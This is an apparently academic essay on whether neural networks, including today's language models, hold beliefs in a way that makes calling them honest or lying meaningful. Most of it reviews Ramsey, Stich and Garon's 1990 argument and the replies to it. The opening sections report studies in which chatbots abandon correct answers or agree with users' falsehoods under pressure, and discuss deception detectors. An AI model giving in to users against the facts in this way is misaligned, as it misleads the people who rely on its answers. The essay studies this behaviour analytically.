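# Whether distributed representations undermine belief-based accounts of AI honesty

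## What the question is and what it assumes

On most accounts of honesty, speakers are honest when their statements match their beliefs and lie when they assert something they do not believe. People now apply these words to artificial intelligence (AI) systems, which presupposes that the systems have beliefs. One reason to doubt this is a 1990 argument in the philosophy of mind that some neural networks store information in a way that leaves no room for separate beliefs. Today's chatbots are also neural networks, and if the same is true of them, "the model lied" may have no clear meaning.

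Suppose a user tells a chatbot that the capital of Australia is Sydney, and the chatbot agrees, although the capital is Canberra. The language model that produces the chatbot's text may have had the fact wrong. Training may have made it agreeable, and the truth played no part in its reply. Or it may have registered the error and agreed anyway, which would usually count as lying if a person did it. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) uses this example and concludes that twelve models from five companies register the error. The paper uses "lying" to mean only that an internal signal separates true assertions from false ones, without implying conscious knowledge or intent.

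Current models still show sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy. Illingworth's *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (2026) describes a study in which UNESCO and University College London challenged 15 models on climate questions they had answered correctly. All 15 gave up a significant share of their correct answers, mostly at the first objection. TWiT.tv's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026) describes a study from the University of Cincinnati and Texas A&M in which repeated pushback could get chatbots to repeat obvious falsehoods, such as that the Earth is flat. The University of Cincinnati says AI companies have made substantial changes since then.

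Behavioural tests can help distinguish ignorance from yielding to pressure, but they don't settle whether a model that yields is lying. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) compares a model's answers to a question with and without pressure. A model that gets the neutral question wrong and then defers probably lacked the knowledge, while one that gets it right and then gives way had the answer and abandoned it. Even then, the model may not have lied, because pressure might change what it takes to be true as well as what it writes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, show that prompts can sometimes appear to do this, so a model that contradicts its earlier answer might be honest both times. Calling the reply a lie requires a claim about what the model believed while producing it, and Smith and colleagues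 suspect that for current models the facts may not determine what that belief was.

### Lying, deceiving and being wrong

No definition of lying is universally accepted. The traditional one, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), is to "make a believed-false statement to another person" with the intention that this person believe it to be true. The statement does not have to be false, as long as the speaker believes it is. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, the prisoner Pablo Ibbieta tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, while believing that the comrade is somewhere else. By chance the comrade is in the cemetery, so the statement is true, but by this definition Ibbieta has still lied.

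In this vocabulary, a statement is "truthful" if the speaker believes it, whether or not it is true. An honest mistake is therefore a truthful statement that is false. For example, someone who sincerely reports that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction, when it has none, is wrong but has not lied.

Unlike lying, deception must succeed and need not involve a false statement. On the traditional definition, to deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to hold a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Suppose John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has been ill for two weeks, which is true, but leaves out that she went on a date with him the night before. If John concludes that she has not seen Valentino, she has deceived John without lying. An honest speaker, in the ordinary sense, neither lies nor deceives.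 *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test for language models, similarly separates honesty from accuracy. Its honesty score compares a model's statement with its belief, and its accuracy score compares the belief with the facts.

It is harder to say whether someone who is indifferent to the truth can deceive. In one example, Michael has no belief either way about whether a bridge is safe, persuades Gertrude that it is, and the bridge turns out to be dangerous. The traditional definition does not count this as deception, because Michael did not believe the bridge was unsafe. The philosopher Thomas Carson's amended definition does, because it requires only that the deceiver not believe what he gets the other person to believe. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on AI "scheming" with the earlier search for language in apes, counts an agent as deceiving only if it privately keeps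 an accurate representation of how things are, a stricter condition than Carson's.

Definitions of lying differ on the same point. Roy Sorensen defines lying as "just asserting what one does not believe", so lacking the belief is enough, whereas the traditional definition requires the speaker to believe the assertion is false. The difference affects a few odd cases among people, but it determines whether a system with no beliefs at all can lie. Such a system could never lie under the traditional definition, while every assertion it made would be a lie under Sorensen's wording, taken literally.

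### What a network stores and what it computes

A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections. Each unit carries a number, its activation, and each connection carries a number, its weight. A unit computes its activation from the units that feed into it:

a_j = f(Σ_i w_ij a_i + b_j)

Here the a_i are the activations of the units that feed into unit j, the w_ij are the weights on those connections, b_j is a constant called the bias, and f is a fixed, simple function. Units are usually arranged in layers. The first layer receives the input, the middle or "hidden" layers process it, and the last layer produces the output. Training runs the network on many examples and adjusts the weights and biases to improve its outputs. After training, the weights and biases stay fixed and store what the network has learned, while the activations change with every input.

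Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, begin with an older model of memory, the semantic network, in which every proposition has its own node. An engineer can delete the node for "cats have paws" without changing the others. A network with distributed representations instead stores each fact across many weights, and each weight helps store many facts.

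A model with two weights can show the difference between local and distributed representations. Let its output be w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where 1 means "true" and 0 means "false". If statement A has the input (1, 0) and statement B has the input (0, 1), each verdict depends on its own weight. The weights (1, 0) mark A true and B false, and changing only the second weight to 1 makes B true. Now suppose A has the input (1, 1) and B has the input (1, −1). The weights (0.5, 0.5) again mark A true and B false, but both verdicts now depend on both weights. Making B true while keeping A true requires changing the weights to (1, 0). Both weights change but only the verdict on B does, so it may be possible to alter a fact separately even if it has no weight of its own.

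A language model is a very large network with a layout called the transformer. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) trace the prompt "New Orleans is in" through one. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. In each layer, a mechanism called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, so that the numbers for "in" come to reflect "New" and "Orleans", and a small ordinary network then transforms each token's numbers further. These changing lists are called activations. The model uses the last token's list at the last layer to compute a probability for each possible next token. A good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. To write text, the system picks a likely token, adds it to the prompt and runs the model again.

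Nothing in this procedure involves truth, so some critics infer that a system which only predicts the next token cannot know or believe anything. Herrmann and Levinstein answer that this inference confuses a system's goal with its means of achieving it. Evolution selects for reproduction, and it produced humans who track the truth in at least some domains. A model might likewise mark sentences internally as true or false because doing so helps it predict text. They regard this as a serious possibility that research could confirm or refute.

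Pandey's experiment examined attention heads, the parallel components that carry out attention in each layer of a model. Pandey measured which heads responded most differently to true and false statements, then used separate questions to measure which responded most differently to users' right and wrong opinions. Between 40% and 87% of the top heads were the same, depending on the model. Switching off the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, raised its rate of agreement with users' errors from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy in judging isolated statements barely changed, from 69% to 70%. So heads that respond to falsehood had been limiting the agreement. It is less clear that they did this by representing the model's belief about the facts, since the model could still judge statements without them.

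### Standing belief and occurrent judgement

Most of what people believe is not on their minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of Harry, who thinks plaid ties are hideous but seldom thinks about them. His view is a standing (or "dispositional") belief, which he holds even when he isn't thinking about it. When he does think about it, he makes an occurrent judgement, which passes. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, applies the distinction to neural networks, where the weights would encode standing beliefs and the activations would encode occurrent judgements.

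A reply of "Sydney" could therefore conflict with what the model's weights dispose it to say or with its activations in this conversation. The weights might dispose the model to answer "Canberra" in almost any conversation, while the activations in this one favour Sydney throughout. Similarly, in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel (2008) discusses a person who sincerely says that the races are intellectually equal but often acts and reacts as if they were not. He concludes that the person's occurrent judgement differs from their dispositional belief. Few would call the person's statement a lie, which suggests that lying has more to do with what a speaker judges at the time than with everything the speaker is disposed to think.

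Yet occurrent judgements cannot account for all of a person's beliefs. Ramsey and colleagues point out that their readers have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, though they probably had not thought about it that day until they read the example. A pattern of activation exists only while the network processes the input that evokes it. A network has only one overall pattern at a time, but a person has a great many beliefs at once, most of them unused.

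### The argument in four steps

The argument against belief-based accounts of AI honesty then runs as follows.

1. Whether a speaker lies, deceives or is honest depends on what the speaker believes.
2. Belief requires propositional modularity: beliefs must be functionally discrete (a system can gain, lose or use one separately from others), they must have meaning, and they must play a causal role in thought and action.
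3. Networks with distributed representations lack propositional modularity.
4. So honesty is undefined for such networks.

Steps 2 and 3 come from an argument about human memory by Ramsey and colleagues, and step 1 turns it into an argument about honesty. They argued that if networks of a certain kind turn out to be the right account of human memory, then beliefs do not exist, any more than phlogiston does. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* calls this the "most widely-debated argument from connectionism to eliminativism". Connectionism models minds as neural networks, and eliminativism is the view that beliefs and similar states do not exist.

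Ramsey and colleagues extend the argument from beliefs to desires and all other attitudes toward propositions, including intentions. If it works, it also removes the intention that the traditional definition of lying requires. Intent is a difficulty even for researchers who accept talk of belief. According to *Think Before You Lie* (2026), whether language models can deceive at all is still debated because internal intent is so hard to establish.

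"Undefined" can mean two things here. A system without beliefs might fail the conditions for lying, so that "the model lied" is always false. Ramsey and colleagues suggest something stronger about their networks, that asking whether a particular belief played a part in a particular episode has no clear meaning. Either way, a developer who wants to compare the honesty of two models has nothing to measure.

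Each premise has opponents. In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) reject the first, at least for deception, which they define as the systematic production of false beliefs in others for some purpose other than truth. Their definition does not require the AI system to have beliefs. Many philosophers reject the second premise. Dispositionalists and interpretationists hold that believing consists in a pattern of actual and potential behaviour, whatever mechanism produces it. On this view, if an alien came to Earth, became a tax lawyer and took up American football, we could say it believed that a field goal is worth three points without looking inside its head.

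The third premise is partly a matter of fact. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that a network might contain an unnoticed discrete code for each proposition, and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument. They left it to critics to show that such a code was likely. Critics are well placed to try with language models because, as Herrmann and Levinstein observe, researchers can read a model's weights and activations directly and change them to see what happens.

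### Three tests for belief

Propositional modularity combines several requirements, and a network could meet some of them and fail others. Three are specific enough to serve as tests.

Common sense allows a person with the relevant background knowledge to gain or lose a single belief while keeping the others. For example, Henry wakes from a nap and has forgotten that the car keys are in the refrigerator, but has forgotten nothing else. Ramsey and colleagues accept that beliefs depend on one another to a degree, since nobody could have this one without knowing something about cars, keys and refrigerators.

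Another assumption is that everyone who holds a given belief, such as that dogs have fur, belongs to a kind, meaning that they have something in common that supports predictions about them. People who think that snow in the mountains will delay the train, and who then learn that it has snowed there, typically expect the train to be late, however much their minds differ otherwise. If the networks that answer "true" to "dogs have fur" had nothing relevant in common inside, saying that they all believe it would group them together without explaining anything about them. There would then be no obvious reason to think that a lie detector developed on one model measures the same thing in another.

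The remaining test is episode-specific causation: one belief can cause a particular inference or statement while another relevant belief plays no part in it. For example, Inspector Clouseau hears the butler say he spent the evening at the village hotel and returned on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. Either belief would justify concluding that the butler is lying. People ordinarily assume that there is usually a fact about whether one belief, the other, or both led Clouseau to that conclusion.

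Of the three, this bears most directly on lying. Ramsey and colleagues remark that a person may have long believed the keys are in the refrigerator and still search the bedroom. Suppose someone asks Henry about the keys during such a search, and he says they must be in the bedroom. He has contradicted something he believes, but he has not lied, because the belief was idle when he spoke. If the belief had been active and he had said "the bedroom" to keep the other person from the car, the same words would have been a lie. To tell the lapse from the lie, we need to know which beliefs influenced that particular reply. The same problem arises when a model has stored the correct capital of Australia but answers "Sydney".

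## 1983–1990: the argument that some neural networks contain no beliefs

The requirement that beliefs be separate and separately active comes from an older dispute about whether people have beliefs at all. Many philosophers regard everyday talk of beliefs and desires as a theory, called folk psychology, that people use to explain and predict one another's behaviour. One of its principles is that someone who wants something, and believes a certain action is the best way to get it, will tend to take that action. If folk psychology is a theory, it could be false, and beliefs, like witches, might not exist.

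The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* traces the view's name to a 1968 article by James Cornman. Paul Churchland, whose 1981 defence of the view shaped the later debate, argued that folk psychology leaves sleep, memory and mental illness largely unexplained and has stagnated for at least 25 centuries. Horgan and Woodward (1985), in *Folk Psychology is Here to Stay*, replied that a theory of ordinary action need not explain sleep, and that a theory can be old and unchanging without being false. For example, people a thousand years ago already judged correctly that lack of water could kill a camel.

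### Stich's case in 1983

In the 1983 book *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science*, the philosopher Stephen Stich compared beliefs with the states that scientific theories of the mind describe. In Horgan and Woodward's summary, Stich argued that research at the time suggested a mature psychology would contain nothing identifiable as a belief. If so, folk psychology would be radically false and people would not have beliefs.

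Bogdan (2015), in *The Architectural Nonchalance of Commonsense Psychology*, finds the notion of propositional modularity in this book. Bogdan's summary adds to the definition that beliefs must have their effects because they are discrete and because of what they mean. If a belief that the train will be late leads someone to take the bus, it must do so because it is a belief about the train being late. Bogdan also points out that the requirement applies to whole beliefs, not to their internal parts. Critics therefore can't answer it just by showing that beliefs need not be built from smaller symbols, the way sentences are built from words.

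Stich also argued that belief is a poor scientific category because folk psychology classifies beliefs by what they are about, a method that is vague and breaks down for very young children and people with mental illness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that an unscientific category can still have members. "Weed" is a poor category for botany because it depends on what gardeners dislike, but weeds exist. If belief were like that, a science of language models might not need the word, but a model could still believe one thing and assert another. To rule out lying, the argument has to show that nothing in the system is a belief.

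### Planets and phlogiston

Stich and Ravenscroft (1993), in *What is Folk Psychology?*, separate four claims that eliminativists tend to make together:

1. "Belief" and "desire" are terms in a commonsense theory of the mind.
2. That theory is seriously mistaken.
3. A mature science of the mind will not refer to beliefs or desires.
4. Beliefs and desires do not exist.

The last claim would affect much more than psychology. Historians could no longer ask whether Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation because he wanted to abolish slavery or because he thought it would weaken the Confederacy, since he would have had neither that desire nor that belief. But the claim doesn't follow simply from the theory being mistaken, though Stich and Ravenscroft note that writers on both sides sometimes seem to assume it does.

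Ramsey and colleagues recognised this gap in 1990. Astronomers before Copernicus were badly wrong about what planets are and how they move, yet nobody concludes that those planets did not exist. In other cases scientists identify the subject of an old theory with something in a new one, as they identified temperature with the average kinetic energy of molecules. But chemists once thought that burning things gave off a substance called phlogiston, and a better theory of combustion contained nothing enough like it to count as the same thing, so they concluded that phlogiston did not exist.

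Whether beliefs are like planets or like phlogiston depends on whether the new theory contains anything similar enough to count as a belief. Ramsey and colleagues admit that no general rule settles this and that it will be a judgement call. They criticise the philosopher William Lycan as too lenient, because he was willing to give up large parts of the commonsense theory of belief and still say that "belief" refers to some information-bearing inner state. By that standard, they argue, one could say that phlogiston exists after all and is really oxygen, and that earlier chemists were just wrong about many of its properties.

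Stich withdrew this reply in *Do True Believers Exist?* (1991). He had come to think that when a theory is seriously wrong, there is generally no fact about whether its terms refer to anything. If folk psychology is as wrong as eliminativists think, then "beliefs do not exist" is neither true nor false. This weakens the inference that a network without modularity has no beliefs, and therefore the claim that it can never lie. It does not solve the problem of telling a lapse from a lie. If nothing settles which stored information produced a reply, an accusation of lying remains hard to assess, even if we still call the stored information "belief".

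### Separate causes and separate memories

Ramsey and colleagues use the example of Alice to illustrate what they take to be the common-sense view of beliefs and desires. Alice wants to send some e-mail and to talk to her research assistant, and she believes she can do both at her office. Either desire, with its matching belief, is reason enough to go. She goes, and on this view her wish to see the assistant could be the whole cause, with her wish to send e-mail playing no part. Had she not wanted to see the assistant, she might still have gone to send e-mail. Which reason moved her is a matter of fact, so if she later explains why she went, her explanation is accurate only if it gives that reason. The same applies to a chatbot that explains its answer.

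The Clouseau example illustrates the same point about beliefs, and Henry's lost memory of the car keys shows that a person can also lose one belief without losing others. Ramsey and colleagues allow that a person may gain or lose several beliefs together. For example, when someone tells Henry that the keys are in the refrigerator, he may also conclude that they are not in the ignition or in his jacket pocket, though he need not.

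Most psychological models of memory before connectionism were consistent with all this. Some stored beliefs as sentence-like strings and copied them one at a time into a small working memory. Others were semantic networks, in which labelled links join each proposition's node to concepts such as "cat" and "paws". An engineer can delete one proposition from such a network and keep the rest. A question sends activation along the links, and if the search ends without reaching a proposition's node, that proposition played no part in the answer.

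In semantic network models, people who share a memory also form a psychological kind. A psychologist might tell subjects that the policeman arrested the hippie and predict how likely they are to remember it. The prediction applies to anyone who hears the sentence, whatever else that person remembers.

### Which networks the argument covers

Ramsey and colleagues restrict their argument to networks that meet three conditions:

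- **Distributed storage.** Nobody can isolate the part of the weights, biases or hidden units that represents a particular proposition.
- **Subsymbolic units.** The individual hidden units do not stand for recognisable things or properties, such as "dog" or "has fur".
- **The psychological level.** The network is a theory of how memory itself works, and not of the machinery on which some other kind of memory runs.

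The last condition limits the argument to neural networks that replace a semantic network rather than implement one. A word processor stores sentences using transistors, and an account of the transistors explains how it stores them without contradicting the statement that it does. If a neural network implemented a semantic network in the same way, separate beliefs could exist at the level of the semantic network.

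Even then, the thesis is conditional. Ramsey and colleagues do not argue that networks of this kind give the right account of human memory, and in 1990 they thought it too early to tell. They point out that someone who finds it absurd to deny that people have beliefs can run the argument backwards and conclude that human memory does not work like these networks. Ramsey (1992), in *Belief and cognitive architecture*, describes a related argument by Jerry Fodor, who defended the reality of beliefs on the grounds that theories on which thinking manipulates symbols are plausible.

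The objection that a network may be a poor model of Henry's memory doesn't apply to language models, because a chatbot's network is its memory rather than a model of it. Anyone who is certain that language models have beliefs must therefore find another fault in the argument. They can deny that belief requires modularity, deny that the storage in these models is of the relevant kind, or argue that the same network can also be correctly described, at a higher level, as containing separate facts that are active separately.

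### Networks A and B

To show what such a memory could look like, Ramsey and colleagues built a small network, Network A, that classified statements about animals. It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They trained it on 16 statements, ten true and six false, using backpropagation, which adjusts weights to reduce errors. Training stopped when the output was consistently above 0.9 for every true statement and below 0.1 for every false one.

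The network received each statement as 16 binary digits, one per input unit. "Dogs have fur" was 11000011 00001111, where the first eight digits stand for dogs and the last eight for fur. Network B had the same design and training, except for an added seventeenth statement, "Fish have eggs". The table lists some of the codes, including those for two statements in neither training set.

| Statement | Animal | Attribute | Correct answer | Used to train |
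|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs have fur | 11000011 | 00001111 | true | A and B |
| Dogs have legs | 11000011 | 00111100 | true | A and B |
| Dogs have fins | 11000011 | 00001100 | false | A and B |
| Fish have legs | 11110000 | 00111100 | false | A and B |
| Fish have fins | 11110000 | 00001100 | true | A and B |
| Cats have legs | 11001100 | 00111100 | true | neither |
| Cats have scales | 11001100 | 00110000 | false | neither |
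| Fish have eggs | 11110000 | 11001000 | true | B only |

The task requires hidden units. Suppose the inputs fed straight into the output, so that the animal and the attribute each added a fixed amount to a total, and a high total meant "true". Since "Dogs have legs" is true and "Fish have legs" is false, the code for dogs would have to add more than the code for fish. But "Fish have fins" is true and "Dogs have fins" is false, so the code for fish would have to add more than the code for dogs. No weights can meet both conditions, but hidden units can combine the animal with the attribute, so that the effect of "legs" on the answer depends on the animal it is paired with.

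When Network A processes "Dogs have fur", the hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, and the output unit combines these into an answer. Half of the 16 inputs are 0, so the weights leading from them contribute nothing. The weights from the other inputs each affect other statements too. Those from the seventh and eighth inputs, for example, affect every statement about dogs. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the representation of one particular proposition played a causal role in the network's answer. The network has stored the information that dogs have fur, in the sense that it gives the right output, but no separate part of the network holds that information.

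Network A also gave the right answers for "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which Ramsey and colleagues mention to rebut the charge that such networks can only repeat what they were taught. However, the codes make this easier than it sounds. Fur, paws, legs and fleas each have at least four 1s in their codes, while scales, fins and gills each have two. A simple rule is therefore to answer "true" for dogs and cats if the attribute has four or more 1s, and "true" for fish if it has fewer. This rule works for all 16 training statements, both new statements about cats, and even "Fish have eggs", whose attribute has three 1s.

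Network A may have learned something close to this rule. If so, it never had to store "dogs have fur" separately, which would explain why it has no separate place for that fact. A network that must store facts that follow no rule, such as the capital of Australia, might have to organise them differently. So the example shows that a network can answer correctly without representing each proposition separately, but it is weak evidence about how large networks store arbitrary facts.

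Ramsey and colleagues introduced Network B to make the contrast with older models more vivid. In a semantic network, anyone could point to the node that holds the extra proposition, "Fish have eggs". Networks A and B differ in many weights, and no particular difference corresponds to that proposition. Ramsey and colleagues add that training on a few more or a few fewer statements would yield yet another network, as different from A and B as those are from each other. All these networks would store the information that dogs have fur, but they would share nothing describable in connectionist terms that supports predictions about them. The people who believe that dogs have fur would then be "a chaotically disjunctive set" and not a psychological kind. Ramsey and colleagues credit this version of the point to Fodor.

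However, comparing two separately trained networks is not a good test of whether a network can gain one belief. Even networks trained on the same statements end up with different weights if training starts from different random values, so some of the differences between A and B may not come from the statement about fish eggs. Henry had the same brain before and after he forgot about the keys, so a closer parallel would be to change one trained network's answer to a single statement and check whether its other answers stay the same. Researchers have since tried this on language models.

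The claim about kinds also depends on how one describes the networks. Two networks can have very different weights and still respond to the same inputs in the same way, or arrange their activations in similar patterns. Ramsey and colleagues did not look for such similarities across networks, but their argument holds only if none of them would support predictions.

### Their replies to objections

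Some critics, including Daniel Dennett, objected that Networks A and B were too small, since a network that handles 15 or 20 propositions might never handle hundreds of thousands. Others complained that people can learn a fact by hearing it once, whereas Network A would need extensive retraining. Ramsey and colleagues answer that these objections apply to connectionism, not to their thesis, which is conditional and remains true even if the networks fail as models of human memory. Language models have since removed the doubt about size. The objection about learning still matters because it concerns whether a network can learn one fact without changing the others, which is one of the marks of a separate belief.

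#### Hidden codes

Another objection is that the propositions might be encoded separately in a way that is hard to see. A word processor can scatter a sentence across a computer's memory, and someone who inspected every address would struggle to find it. Someone who understood the system could still erase that sentence without changing the others. The weights of a neural network might encode propositions in a similar way.

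Ramsey and colleagues conceded this possibility but left it to critics to show that it was likely. That was reasonable in 1990, when nobody had a method for finding such codes, and in 1994 Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel took up the challenge. Later experiments could support the objection by removing one fact from a language model without damaging unrelated ones. That evidence would be incomplete, because a fact that researchers can remove separately might not be separately active when the model answers a question.

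#### Patterns of activation

Some critics proposed that a belief is the pattern of activation across the hidden units. The four hidden-unit values for "Dogs have fur" mark a point in a four-dimensional space, and each proposition has its own point. Ramsey and colleagues use the kangaroo example to reply that such patterns don't last as long as beliefs do.

The proposal has a further problem, because Network A also produces a pattern for "Fish have fleas", which it classifies as false. A pattern therefore shows only that the network is processing a proposition, and something more must mark the proposition as accepted. In Network A, the output weights mark acceptance. The output rises and falls with a weighted sum of the four hidden values, so the four weights define a direction in the space of those values that separates all the true training statements from all the false ones.

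Since 2022, researchers have searched language models for such a direction. Finding one would be more informative than finding one in Network A, because nobody trains language models just to label statements true or false. But Network A has had such a direction from the start, and Ramsey and colleagues still deny that the network contains beliefs. The direction encodes whether the network labels a statement true or false, but not which stored facts led to that label.

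The objection that activations are too short-lived weakens an account of honesty less than one of belief in general, because an occurrent judgement doesn't have to last. If a model's activations mark "The capital of Australia is Sydney" as false while the model is asserting it, they may provide what lying requires, provided they amount to a judgement and have some influence on the reply.

#### Dispositions

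Another reply, close to one that Ned Block and Frank Jackson suggested, is that a belief may be a disposition. A sugar cube is soluble even when there is no water nearby. In the same way, Network A is always disposed to produce a certain pattern when it receives "Dogs have fur", whatever it is processing at the moment. If that disposition is the belief, the network keeps the belief while it processes other inputs, and it can have many beliefs at once.

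Ramsey and colleagues accept that these dispositions last but deny that they can be active separately. When Clouseau says that the butler did it, he may have just inferred this from his belief about the train, his belief about the hotel or both, or he may be reporting an earlier conclusion. A network responding to one statement is also disposed to respond in certain ways to others, but they see no sense in which one of those other dispositions contributed to the present response while another did not. In Network A, the same weights underlie all of these dispositions.

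Their reply is strongest for small networks such as A, which compute a verdict in one pass and contain nothing like an inference from one stored fact to another. A language model passes activations through many layers and can write out intermediate steps, so an experimenter has more to trace. If tracing shows that the model used one stored fact and not another to reach a particular answer, then the distinction that Ramsey and colleagues could not make sense of is meaningful for that model. Philosophers who hold that a belief just is a disposition would not ask for this evidence.

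Removing a fact from a model to see whether its answer changes may not show whether that fact produced the original answer. In 1991 the philosopher Andy Clark proposed that a belief caused an action if the person would not have acted without it. Stich objected that Clouseau might have reached his conclusion from his belief about the train alone, without using his belief about the hotel. Yet if he had not known about the train, he might have remembered the hotel and reached the same conclusion. The belief about the train would then have caused a conclusion that he would have reached without it. Similarly, if an experimenter disables one stored fact in a language model and gets the same answer, that fact may still have produced the original answer, and another fact may have taken its place. To rule this out, the experimenter also needs evidence about what was active in the model during the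 original answer.

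## 1990–1995: replies that belief never required separate inner parts

Many critics thought the argument was wrong about what people mean by "belief". If ordinary talk of beliefs implies nothing about separate inner parts, a network without such parts could still believe things and assert what it does not believe. Some of these critics rejected the second step of the argument, that belief requires propositional modularity. Others accepted something like propositional modularity but denied that it requires a separate part of the network for each belief. The critics also disagreed about whether beliefs cause what people do, and some accusations of lying depend on whether they do.

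### A craft and the theory of it

Dennett (1991), in *Two Contrasts*, replied to Ramsey and colleagues by calling folk psychology a craft. People are very good at anticipating what others will do, mostly without putting anything into words. Dennett distinguishes this skill from what people say about how it works, much of which he thinks could be false.

*Dennett's Response to Eliminativism*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Hong Kong, describes one of Dennett's examples. An imaginary people think that tiredness comes from things in the body called "fatigues", and they can only say "I'm tired" by saying "I have fatigues". When a scientist tells them that fatigues don't exist, they tell the scientist to run around the block a few times and then see. They are wrong about what tiredness is, but they can still tell who is tired. Similarly, discovering that no inner item corresponds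 to a belief might correct our theory of belief without showing that nobody believes anything.

In *True Believers*, Dennett contrasts two ways of thinking about whether a person has a certain belief. It could be like having a virus, which is an internal fact that observers can only guess at from outside, or like having style or talent, which is a matter of interpretation. His own test is behavioural. We take the "intentional stance" toward something when we assume it is rational, ascribe beliefs and desires to it on that assumption, and predict what it will do. A trapper can outwit a raccoon this way while knowing nothing about its brain. For Dennett, anything we can predict reliably and in great detail this way is a believer, whatever is inside it.

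Stich (1994), in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, accepts that the 1990 argument fails from the start if Dennett is right. But he also reports a standard objection to Dennett's view. Dennett's test seems to count anything that behaves just as a believer would as a believer, including a robot that looks up its response to every situation in an enormous table, or a human-looking creature that Martians steer from far away. The Martian case matters for honesty because if the creature tells someone a falsehood, the Martians are the ones lying.

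### Inner causes without inner parts

Frances Egan's *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* (1995) denies that the Martian puppet has beliefs, but does not require beliefs to be separate inner parts. Egan agrees with Ramsey and colleagues that folk psychology is committed to something like propositional modularity, including the claim that beliefs are inner causes. When we say that a woman quit smoking because she believed it was affecting her health, "because" seems to mean the same as in "the fire started because the wiring was overloaded". The puppet has no beliefs of its own because its behaviour does not come from its own inner states. Egan compares it to a person who kills under hypnosis, whom a court would not convict of murder.

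Egan denies that people have any view about how these inner causes are built. She calls this position minimalism, and notes that Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit, among others, had defended versions of it. On this view, beliefs and desires are whatever inner states fit certain everyday generalisations. One is that a person who believes p, and comes to believe that if p then q, will normally come to believe q. The generalisation covers what beliefs are about and what they lead to, but not what realises them.

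Egan then finds a gap in the 1990 argument. Two of its steps, in her reconstruction, are:

1. No identifiable part of the network represents any one proposition.
2. So it is implausible that representing any one proposition makes a difference to what the network computes.

The second claim follows from the first only if a representation must be a separate part to have effects. Ramsey and colleagues do not argue for this, and Egan points out that researchers who study distributed representations generally assume that these representations have effects.

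Egan thinks a belief could still be a cause even if a complete theory of the network never needed to mention the complicated state that realises it. She compares the belief with the gene for sickle cell anaemia, which geneticists treat as a distinct unit and describe as causing the disease. Biochemistry may have no general law about that particular arrangement of molecules, but this does not make the geneticists wrong.

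The analogy supports Egan on the question of levels, since a cause need not be a unit in every science that describes it. It helps less with distributed storage. The sickle cell gene occupies its own stretch of DNA, and by the late 1950s biochemists had traced the disease to one altered amino acid in haemoglobin. A cell can use this gene while others are inactive. In Network A, the same weights serve every statement about dogs, so there is no similar mechanism for making one stored fact active and another inactive. Egan suggests that the network's weights and learning history may explain its standing beliefs, and that its current activations may explain the beliefs active in a particular episode. Researchers can use this suggestion to decide where to look, but they still need an account of what makes an activation pattern the work of one stored fact rather than another.

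Her evidence that people make no assumptions about inner structure comes partly from child psychology. By the age of six or seven, children use the concepts of belief, desire and intention competently, and nothing suggests that they have views about how the mind stores beliefs. Stich had asked for this kind of evidence a year earlier, when he complained that philosophers, himself included, made claims about what "the folk" think without empirical evidence.

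However, a claim can commit people to something they have never thought about. A child may say that her brother came into the kitchen because he wanted cake, not because he wanted to help. She has no theory of memory or mental parts, but she has said that one desire caused him to come in and the other did not. If that can be true only of a mind whose states are separately active, her claim requires such a mind, whether or not she realises it. Ramsey and colleagues rely on this requirement, and evidence about children's opinions cannot settle whether it holds.

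### A dilemma about architecture

Bogdan, who presented an early version of his argument in December 1991, distinguishes two readings of propositional modularity. The weaker reading requires only that some mechanism produce the separate beliefs we talk about, as paper transactions carry out exchanges of money. Any mechanism that produced them would satisfy this requirement, so discovering that minds are connectionist networks could not refute it. The stronger reading requires the mechanism itself to contain separate, sentence-like units. Connectionism could refute that, but someone would still have to show that ordinary talk of belief assumes it.

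Bogdan looks for such evidence in three places and finds none. First, the concept of a thinker seems to require only something that solves problems and pursues goals. Introspection doesn't provide the evidence either. Much spontaneous thought feels like a loose flow of half-formed ideas, and when thought seems orderly, as when people talk to themselves, they are observing its products and not the mechanism behind them.

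The third place is the way people ascribe beliefs. Someone can truly say that David believes the sand is hot whether David is an adult, a small child or a chimpanzee, and whether or not he has words for sand or heat. People also draw distinctions in their ascriptions that nobody expects to find in the brain. We distinguish seeing the boat from seeing that it was a boat, without supposing that the viewer has one visual system for objects and another for facts. Bogdan infers that the grammar of an ascription is a poor guide to the structure of the mind it describes.

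Not tying belief to a particular mechanism also helps answer the complaint that the many networks that store "dogs have fur" have nothing useful in common. Clark answers in *Beyond Eliminativism* that a good higher-level description may group mechanisms that are physically quite different, even if it picks out no discrete state in any of them. Pendulum clocks and quartz watches work differently inside, but knowing that both keep time lets us predict what both will read in an hour. In the same way, "believes that dogs have fur" could support predictions about two networks with very different weights. We would be justified in using that description only if such predictions succeeded, and 16 answers about animals give us few chances to test them.

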